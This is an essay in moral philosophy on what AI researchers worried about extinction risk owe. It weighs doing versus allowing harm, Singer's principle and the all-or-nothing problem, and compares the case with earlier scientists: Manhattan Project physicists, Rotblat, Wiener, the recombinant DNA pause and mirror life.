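The usual argument that a career in safety is optional relies on the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it (Woollard, 2024, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*). Philippa Foot illustrated it with a driver who is hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may pass one other person who needs rescuing, although that person will die. But she may not drive over someone trapped on the only road to reach the five. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people think only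 the second choice is wrong.

For AI researchers, the argument goes like this:

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it.
2. People must avoid gravely endangering others even at a high cost to themselves, but they needn't pay a high cost to protect others from danger.
3. Capabilities research that accelerates the risk endangers others, whereas declining to do safety research only fails to protect them.
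4. A career spent reducing the risk has a high cost.
5. So a worried researcher must stop accelerating the risk, but needn't spend a career reducing it.

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject premise 1, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that almost all their opponents accept it. Rejecting the premise has the uncomfortable implications that bombing civilians is acceptable whenever it reduces total deaths in a war, and that letting distant children die of measles is as bad as killing them.

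In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay he wrote years before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith objected that the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it doesn't matter in the right way to the victims. Someone about to be killed by a superintelligence would hardly feel better on learning that a particular mathematician had only failed to prevent it. This is a good objection if the distinction is supposed to measure how bad the harm is, but the distinction may instead be meant to leave people some control over their own lives. Anyone can avoid building dangerous AI and still become a nurse or a violinist. If failing to prevent extinction were as wrong as helping to cause it, every talented mathematician in the world would have to work on AI safety.

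Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, although people often treat them as the same claim. It may be harder to justify killing one person than letting one person die, but that doesn't show that anyone may let thousands die to avoid a pay cut. The scale of extinction therefore gives more reason to doubt premise 2 than premise 1.

The argument does imply that a researcher can't make up for staying in pretraining by, for example, giving half their salary to safety research. On the usual view of supererogation, going beyond one's duty in one respect doesn't simply cancel a breach of duty in another.

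### What Singer's principle would ask

Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while people in East Bengal were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. He argued that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer thought that distance made no moral difference, and that a person's duty didn't shrink because others could also help.

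Suppose a career in safety research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would save 8,300 lives in expectation, or about one for every ten hours of a forty-year working life. If a researcher were offered a job in which they could save a drowning child every ten hours, it would be hard to justify turning it down because their current job paid better.

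But nobody knows whether one in a million is the right figure. If the true figure were one in a billion, the whole career would save about eight people. Someone who gave $20,000 a year to the best global health charities for forty years would save about 160, assuming it costs $5,000 to save a life. The career would save as many if it lowered the risk by roughly one in 50 million. If we count only people now alive, Singer's principle therefore favours safety work for those who can expect to lower the risk by more than that, and may favour malaria nets for everyone else. It supports a demanding duty to help, though not necessarily by working on AI.

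### Demandingness, family and skills

A researcher who followed the principle literally would have to change jobs and also give up savings, evenings and hobbies, until giving up more would mean losing something as important as the good it did. Susan Wolf argued in 1982 that most of us wouldn't want to live entirely like this, or to have a friend who did.

A less demanding principle would still require you to save a child drowning in a pond, but not to make large sacrifices. Theron Pummer suggests in *Risky Giving* that a substantial loss to you, or to people near and dear to you, can matter roughly as much as preventing something very bad. On this principle, nobody has to make themselves poor, and a researcher may refuse a career that would make them miserable, though they would still have to help in some less burdensome way.

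People can also limit how much they give. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits Singer's essay with helping to inspire the modern effective giving movement, yet the organisation's members pledge 10% of their income, far less than his principle would require. The same share of a forty-year career is four years. No argument shows that 10% is the right share, but someone who gives four years to safety work has a much better answer to Singer than someone who gives none.

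Family obligations are harder to set aside than hobbies because they are duties themselves. A researcher who turns down a job at a small non-profit organisation because they pay for a disabled brother's care isn't choosing comfort over other people's lives. The brother could also die if AI causes extinction, but a career that lowers that risk by one in a million would barely make him safer, whereas losing his carers would hurt him immediately. This obligation justifies keeping only as much income as the family needs. It doesn't explain why a researcher who earns $2 million a year couldn't manage on $300,000.

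The objection about skills is partly about what counts as an option. Timmerman points out in *Effective Altruism’s Underspecification Problem* that whether an act is required or optional can depend on which alternatives are available, and that it is surprisingly hard to say which ones are. A case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) shows why. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. If he accepts, he could write the review on time, but he knows he would put it off and never write it. Some philosophers think he should accept because he could do the job well, and others think he should refuse because he wouldn't actually write the review.

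A pretraining researcher may be capable of excellent safety research if they persevere, but suspect that they would get bored and drift back to making models faster. If they really would, it is better to leave the safety post to somebody else. But they should be slow to accept this prediction about themselves, because it excuses them from the safety work. They could test it with a six-month trial.

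### The All or Nothing Problem

Even if nobody has to make a large sacrifice for safety, someone who makes one anyway may not be free to direct it however they like. Joe Horton raised this issue in 2017 with a case in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, or you can lose both your arms saving either one child or both.

Nobody could demand that you sacrifice your arms, so you may do nothing. Saving only one child seems wrong, because you would leave the other to die for no reason. But if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you should presumably do the permissible one. It seems to follow that if you won't save both children, you should save neither, which is absurd.

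Dev, the capabilities researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, could face a similar choice. Suppose he earns $900,000 a year and has these options:

| Option | Dev's salary | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in capabilities research | $900,000 | He goes on accelerating it |
| Leave to teach mathematics | $100,000 | He stops accelerating it |
| Leave for safety or policy work | $100,000 | He stops accelerating it and helps to reduce it |

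Suppose for now that losing $800,000 a year is a large enough cost to make staying permissible. Teaching then resembles saving one child, and safety work resembles saving both. If Dev is willing to live on $100,000, the lost salary can't be his reason for choosing teaching over safety work, because he would lose the same amount either way. He isn't required to give up the money, but if he does, he needs some other reason not to take the job that does more good.

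Horton concluded that willingness to make the sacrifice removes the excuse, so anyone prepared to save one child must save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, pointed out two awkward results of this view. No sacrifice that anyone makes for other people would go beyond duty, since everyone who makes one was willing to. Generous people would also have more demanding duties than selfish ones. If Dev seriously considered leaving and then stayed, he would have done wrong, while a colleague who would never give up a dollar would have done nothing wrong by staying.

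Muñoz gives a simpler explanation in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Your right to keep your arms doesn't entitle you to waste them once you decide to give them up. The right makes doing nothing permissible, but not better than saving one child. So even though saving only one is wrong, it doesn't follow that you should save nobody instead.

If Dev has firmly decided against safety work, it would be foolish to tell him to stay in pretraining on the grounds that teaching is wrong and staying isn't. Pummer gives the example of a button that saves a hundred children but drops you into red-hot coals, and a second button that does the same and also saves another child's foot. It would be wrong to press the first button when you could press the second, but if you aren't going to press the second, you may certainly press the first. In the same way, if Dev won't do safety work, he may still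 leave to teach.

McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, thinks the timing of a person's sacrifice can affect whether helping is a duty. He discusses Shelly Kagan's example of someone who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. Once inside, the rescuer has already taken the risk, so saving the child requires no further sacrifice and becomes a duty. But if the child and the bird were near different entrances, the rescuer would have to choose before taking any risk. McMahan doubts that choosing the bird would then break a duty, although he finds this conclusion hard to accept.

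On McMahan's view, Dev's duty could depend on whether he resigns before he looks for work. If he does, he is like someone already inside the building, whereas if he compares two job offers while still at the lab, he is like someone outside it. It would be strange if Dev could avoid a duty by interviewing before he resigns. Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give*, avoids this result by arguing that it is wrong to do much less good when doing more would require no greater sacrifice, whether or not one has already made the sacrifice. In his example, you can sacrifice an arm to stop either a train that will kill one person or a train that will kill a hundred. You may keep your arm, but it would be wrong to sacrifice it to save the one instead of the hundred.

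The sacrifices have to be equal, though, and salary is only part of them. Pummer also counts losses to a person's projects and relationships. If Dev has wanted to teach since he was a boy and would dread every day of policy work, then policy work is a bigger sacrifice for him. A mild preference for teaching isn't enough, since Pummer thinks it would still be wrong to save the one person if saving the hundred meant getting a sore throat as well as losing an arm. Dev's pupils would also lose a good teacher if he chose policy work, whereas nobody in Horton's case loses anything if you save both children. But the pupils could probably find another teacher more easily than a safety team could find someone like Dev.

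All this assumed that Dev may stay at the lab. If he has a duty to desist, he must leave, whatever he does next and whether or not he is willing to bear the cost. He is then like someone already inside the burning building, and the case for safety work is stronger, because he isn't permitted to keep the $900,000.

### What past contributors and experts owe

In the argument from premises 1 to 5, a researcher who has stopped accelerating the risk counts as a bystander. That term is accurate for a biologist who never worked on AI, but less accurate for someone whose training methods two frontier labs still use.

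Suppose a cook discovers that he has accidentally served a poisoned meal, and he has the antidote. If he withholds it, the diners will die from what he gave them, so he is doing more than failing to help. Philosophers call this allowing oneself to have done harm, and they disagree about how it fits the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's argument that reasons for thinking it worse than merely allowing harm seem to make it as bad as doing harm. Whichever view is right, the cook must do more than a passer-by with the same antidote.

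Researchers who added to the danger in the past are in a similar position while it still exists. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so they can make amends only by lowering the risk beforehand. Pummer sets aside duties of compensation, so his conclusion that doing nothing is permissible doesn't settle what these researchers owe.

It is reasonable to ask them to remove about as much risk as they added, but that could be impossible. In the earlier example, each year of Dev's work brought dangerous AI forward by an hour, which added about 1.1 in a million to the chance of extinction. Three years would add 3.4 in a million, so if a career in safety research removes one in a million, Dev would need more than three careers to make up for them. These figures are guesses, and a good safety researcher might remove far more. Still, a duty of repair needs a limit, or one early job could commit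 a person to repair work for life.

A sensible limit would depend on what the researcher knew and what they gained. Someone who did pretraining in 2019 without having heard of the danger owes less than someone who expected catastrophe and kept working. But even people who did nothing wrong have a weak claim to keep large profits they made by endangering others. Giving some of those profits to safety work is the most obvious way to make amends, and it requires no research talent.

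Expertise creates a different duty, which also falls on people who have never worked at a lab. When a passenger collapses on a plane, a doctor on board has more reason to help than anyone else. In Britain, the General Medical Council tells doctors to offer help in emergencies, taking account of their own safety, their competence and whether other care is available. The same considerations apply well to AI researchers. Probably no more than a few thousand people have worked on pretraining the largest models, so a government that wants to know whether it could detect a secret training run has few people to ask.

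But the doctor's duty ends when the plane lands, and nobody expects the doctor to make a career of treating passengers. Rare expertise is therefore a strong reason to review a draft law or spend two months advising an inspector, but a much weaker reason to change careers. Firefighters have a duty to take risks that other people needn't take, but they accepted that duty with the job, and pretraining researchers made no such promise.

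### Which kind of help

A researcher who decides to help has several options, and each can go wrong.

| Form of help | Likely cost to a former capabilities researcher | How it could do harm by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Often lower pay, but familiar work | It makes AI more capable or easier to sell |
| Policy work | Much lower pay, and new skills to learn | It leads to a rule that backfires |
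| Public explanation | Less privacy, and perhaps no way back into the industry | It attracts people to the technology |
| Funding | Money, but little time | It pays for work that speeds up AI |

Technical safety research is the easiest work for most of these researchers to move into, but RLHF shows that its side effects can be large. Policy work uses less of what they know, and a policy mistake can affect a whole country at once. For example, a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would encourage companies to make models more capable with less computation. If they succeeded, many more groups could afford to build dangerous systems.

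Even public explanation carries a risk, because a warning that AI could be immensely powerful can also encourage ambitious people to build it. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, might have done more than anyone to accelerate it. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject and had helped DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but warnings could plausibly have this effect. The risk is smaller now because governments and investors already know that AI is powerful. A researcher who explains why nobody can control a superintelligence is unlikely to give anyone the idea of building one.

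Funding takes the least time, and donors can do it badly without noticing. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, partly so that Karnofsky could join its board and influence its approach to safety. Five years later, companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also gave money to AI safety, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. A court later convicted him of fraud. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord cited him as an example of how people trying to do good on a large scale can do massive damage, perhaps by taking too many risks or trampling over others.

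These dangers affect the argument about duty as well as the choice of career. Someone who speeds up AI while trying to make it safe has contributed to harm, so the stricter standard applies to their work, however good their intentions. Teaching mathematics is better than running a safety project that is as likely to increase the risk as to reduce it. Small, reversible help, such as checking other people's safety research or answering officials' questions, is a good start for a researcher who can't tell whether their project would increase or reduce the risk.

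### When speaking costs a livelihood

Warning people is also a kind of help, so the exemption for large sacrifices should apply to it. If speaking publicly would end a researcher's career and their right to live in the country, it seems similar to what Urmson's doctor did. We can admire researchers who do it without blaming those who don't.

The exemption covers only disclosures that would require that much sacrifice. A researcher for whom posting under their own name is too risky may still be able to answer an anonymous survey or sign a joint statement with their name withheld, as some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. How far the sacrifice excuses silence also depends on the researcher's other conduct. It excuses Carla much less, because she has a false impression of her own to correct. Someone who still does capabilities research is in between. The risk to their livelihood may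 excuse them from speaking, but not from looking for a job in which they could speak.

Coxon's resignation fits Horton's problem surprisingly well. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he had moved to safety work a week before he resigned. He had already decided to give up the job and his unvested shares when he thought of speaking out, so a public statement added comparatively little to his sacrifice, and silence would have wasted most of it. According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he accepted that his departure alone wouldn't slow the race and presented it as adding one more insider's voice. Leaving may have been more than anyone could demand of him, but on McMahan's reasoning, speaking out afterwards was probably a duty.

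Other people can make it less risky for researchers to speak out. If a charity promised two years' salary and a visa lawyer to anyone who lost a job for describing the danger honestly, doing so would take less courage, and far fewer researchers could justify silence by saying that speaking out would ruin them.

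## How earlier scientists disclosed, paused or left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the American atomic bomb project in December 1944 without telling his colleagues why, because security officials had threatened to arrest him if he did, according to an account published in The New York Review of Books after his death. Some other scientists who worried about their own research spoke up and kept working, while others checked the danger in private and told the public nothing.

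### Whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists working with J. Robert Oppenheimer realised that an atomic explosion would be hot enough to make light atoms fuse. Fusion releases more heat, so one bomb might in theory ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans and start a fire that spread around the planet. According to Nautilus, Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

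Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Accounts differ on the probability he gave her. PJ Media (2025), a political news site, says Compton decided beforehand that the work should go ahead only if the chance of this was below three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that figure, and presents it as a calculated estimate that Compton accepted.

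Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, denied that there had been any probability of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his published reply that ignition was "simply impossible". He told the journalist John Horgan that his only worry before the first test, in July 1945, was that the device for starting the chain reaction might fail.

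Three of the project's scientists set out the argument in report LA-602, a year after that test. Wherever they lacked data, they assumed the most dangerous value. They found that hot air would always lose more energy through radiation from its electrons than it gained from fusing nitrogen nuclei. The losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains, and that minimum came at a temperature that no bomb then planned could produce in enough air. Even so, they called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support, a more cautious conclusion than Bethe's "simply impossible".

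The public did not hear that atomic bombs might ignite the air or the sea until after the war, when Bethe assured a Senate committee that this was "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. An earlier warning would have revealed the project to Germany.

The air didn't burn, but it probably wouldn't have even if the chance had been one in three, so the outcome is poor evidence that the physicists were right to go ahead. Their decision should be judged by how good their calculations were, and American weapons scientists sometimes got things badly wrong. In 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

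As with AI, a few insiders were judging a danger to everyone, but the physicists could calculate it. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times that chance. Anyone who admires Compton's reported rule would have to explain why they accept so much more risk now. They could at least set a limit before seeing the estimate, as he reportedly did.

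### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat had started bomb research in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared Germany would build a bomb first and hoped a British one would deter Hitler. At Los Alamos, in March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In October James Chadwick, head of the British team, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans weren't working on a bomb. Rotblat decided to leave, he recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

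Security officers had by then compiled a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could show that the dates in it were wrong. They let him leave on condition that he told nobody his reasons, and he and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true but not his full reason. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the way to New York.

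Threats explain Rotblat's silence during the war but not for the next forty years. In the interview he said he hadn't wanted to talk about his departure, and wrote about it only when an editor pressed him. He left in 1944 but didn't fully explain why until *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). In the meantime he had moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition about atomic energy, and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

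In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The first test took place seven months after he sailed, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. He had joined only because he feared a German bomb, and by October 1944 that reason had gone. This is a better argument for his leaving than the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize he shared with Pugwash, which recognized his later work.

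Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason he had, but they stayed. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his article, lists the reasons they gave him. Most often, they wanted to see whether their predictions would come true. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral worries and were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

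This is awkward for AI researchers who say they work only because less careful rivals would otherwise win, since almost everyone at Los Alamos carried on after Germany dropped out. A researcher who gives this reason could write down now what would convince them that the race was over. The comparison is imperfect because today's rivals plainly exist, so researchers are unlikely to get news like Chadwick's that a rival has given up. Rotblat also wasn't acting on an estimate of human extinction, and he admitted that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar war came again.

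### Warnings to officials

In June 1945, seven scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent a report to the Secretary of War. They argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would help start an arms race, in which the United States couldn't keep its lead for long. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A few days later, four senior advisers, including Compton and Oppenheimer, told the government they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

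Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, signed by seventy people, asked him not to use the bomb unless detailed surrender terms had been made public and Japan had still refused to surrender. Groves held the petition back, and Truman almost certainly never read it. When Szilard tried to publish it after Hiroshima, the army classified it.

The signatories warned officials, told the public nothing and didn't stop work. Stopping would have changed little, because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part by then. They also didn't speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory that July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, 15% wanted to leave the choice to the military, and 11% opposed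 any use in the war.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, so Franck's group was right that the American monopoly would be short. That doesn't prove a demonstration would have prevented the arms race.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also asked a government to act while they kept their jobs. The OpenAI staff who emailed executives about unsafe testing had no more success than Szilard. But the Chicago scientists could have gone to prison for telling a newspaper, whereas AI researchers can legally say they fear extinction. An AI researcher who has warned only their managers therefore can't claim Szilard's excuse.

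### Wiener's refusal

Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* describes how Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on an automatic anti-aircraft gun during World War II. After the war, a researcher at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*.

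Norbert Wiener believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and wouldn't protect anyone at home. He wrote that after Hiroshima, sharing scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent, and that the makers of the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He didn't expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He published the letter so that other scientists could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests.

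Wiener conceded that the company could get the paper from the government agency that owned it, so his refusal was only a protest. In *Pure Science*, the socialist journalist Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Missile development continued. Wiener lost some military research money but kept his post because he was an established professor.

Wiener's example is relevant to AI researchers who publish their methods, because they too can choose what to release. It also shows that a refusal can start a public argument even when someone else will supply the information. It is less useful for judging whether leaving a lab makes a difference, because Wiener withheld an old paper that was already in an archive, while a researcher who leaves pretraining withholds work that nobody has done yet.

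### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Over the next few years it became much easier to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different species.

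In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including inventors of the new methods, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they had little data and were relying on their judgement of what might go wrong.

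Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Laboratories could restart most of the work if their precautions matched the estimated danger, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside. The riskiest experiments stayed off limits. James Watson, who had signed the letter, by then wanted to lift the pause without new rules. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than many had feared.

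These scientists disclosed the danger, stopped the work and helped to make it safer, all within a year. Most of them lost a few months of work. Recombinant DNA later gave diabetics a new source of insulin and has caused no known epidemic, but that doesn't show whether the pause was necessary or a waste of time. In 1974, scientists could learn more about a risk that nobody had measured by delaying their work only briefly.

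In both this case and AI, some of the field's leaders raised the alarm before they could prove anything. But most of the biology laboratories depended on public grants, so governments could enforce rules by withholding money, while the leading AI companies have investors who expect enormous profits from continuing. Biologists could also start with weak bacteria, watch what happened and loosen the rules step by step. AI companies can test today's models in a similar way, though a safe result may be little evidence about a much more capable system that can recognise a test.

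### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Its parts would fit together normally, but immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria might not work on it, because they mostly recognise their targets by shape.

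McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that two chemists warned about escaped mirror life as early as 1992. Interest in making it grew anyway, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $3 million to a project to design and build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who was working towards a mirror cell, told Zimmer (2024) that she found the idea "inherently incredibly cool".

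Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his worries to Open Philanthropy, which brought researchers on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. The group spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason to think the danger wasn't real, and found none. Common Dreams reports that Adamala had already changed course by the time the group went public.

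In December 2024 she and 37 others published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They couldn't rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. Most of the group had been sceptical at first. They pointed out that laboratories have accidents, and that once someone had made a weakened mirror bacterium, others could fairly easily remove the safeguards. The benefits were small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Although the group gave no probability of catastrophe, they made clear exactly what they feared and why.

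They thought nobody should make mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it was safe, or make a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. The former mirror-cell researchers therefore had to give up a scientific ambition but not their careers, since other work on synthetic cells and mirror molecules could continue.

Some scientists thought the article exaggerated the danger of mirror organisms. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, argued that it said too little about how immune systems might respond and how many drugs might help, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China as saying that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and reports that he and others think a broad moratorium on early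 research is premature. Zhu is working on a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*. A mirror ribosome could help to make drugs, but a mirror cell would also need one.

People who oversee such research were unsure too. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes polls of 125 biosafety officers, scientists, policy analysts and others. In the polls, 34% said creating mirror life would be "very" or "extremely" risky, and 36% didn't know how risky it would be. Forty-two percent were unsure whether to prohibit research aimed at creating it.

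Institutions have since moved towards the authors' position. Nearly 100 people at a 2025 meeting at Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health. In March 2026 a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but acknowledged that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that no binding global ban exists.

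*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and gives expert estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years. But related work has continued, and in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, assembled from non-living parts, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times also cites Amodei's argument that sufficiently powerful AI could make mirror life possible much sooner.

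The stronger evidence that the warning worked is that people who wanted to build a mirror bacterium stopped, and funders refused to pay for it. The absence of a disaster is almost no evidence either way, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by now even without the warning.

Mirror life is the case most similar to superintelligence in one respect, because nobody can fully test how bad it would be without making it. It also shows that researchers can change their minds about their own life's work when critics from other fields examine the danger with them. The comparison fails on the benefits, because biologists can get most of what they want from mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium, whereas Bostrom and many people in the labs hope that superintelligence will do things nothing else could. Adamala's group also had at least a decade to act, far longer than Coxon thinks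 AI researchers have.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Did the field agree? | Could rivals continue? | How costly was stopping? | Could anyone test the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Largely, that it wouldn't happen | Germany could, as far as the Allies knew | Possibly losing the war | Yes, by calculation |
| Rotblat | No, almost everyone stayed | Germany had dropped out | A spying accusation and a new field | The bomb's power, but not an arms race |
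| Franck and Szilard | No | The Soviet Union could, within years | They asked for restraint, not an end to research | Not the arms race they predicted |
| Wiener | No | Yes, using the same paper | Some research money | Yes, for missiles, but not for their political effects |
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly, on a short pause | Yes, but they paused too | A few months | Yes, in small steps |
| Mirror life | Mostly on the organism, not on the steps towards it | Few, if any, were trying | A scientific ambition | Only in part |
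| Frontier AI | No | Yes | Very high for companies, high for many staff | Only in part |

A whole field held back only twice, over recombinant DNA and mirror life. Both times, scientists lost little by stopping, and no rival was about to gain much by continuing. AI differs in both respects, so a voluntary pause by all the labs seems much less likely. Two examples can't establish a rule, though, and famous cases are a biased sample, because scientists who quietly drop a dangerous idea rarely become known for it.

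These features affect the three duties differently. One person's departure achieves less if rivals can continue and stopping is expensive, as Rotblat and Wiener both found, but neither condition makes it harder to tell the truth. Disagreement within the field doesn't justify silence either. The DNA researchers and Adamala's group both published while the danger was uncertain, and said how uncertain it was.

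Researchers can also create agreement. There was little agreement on mirror life until Esvelt and a funder brought together people who wanted to build it and people who could find flaws in the idea. AI labs and their critics could try the same, but they would also have to decide how early in the research to stop, a problem biologists haven't solved. It would be harder for AI because a lab could train a dangerous model and mistake it for another useful product, while a biologist can at least tell when a mirror cell starts to divide.
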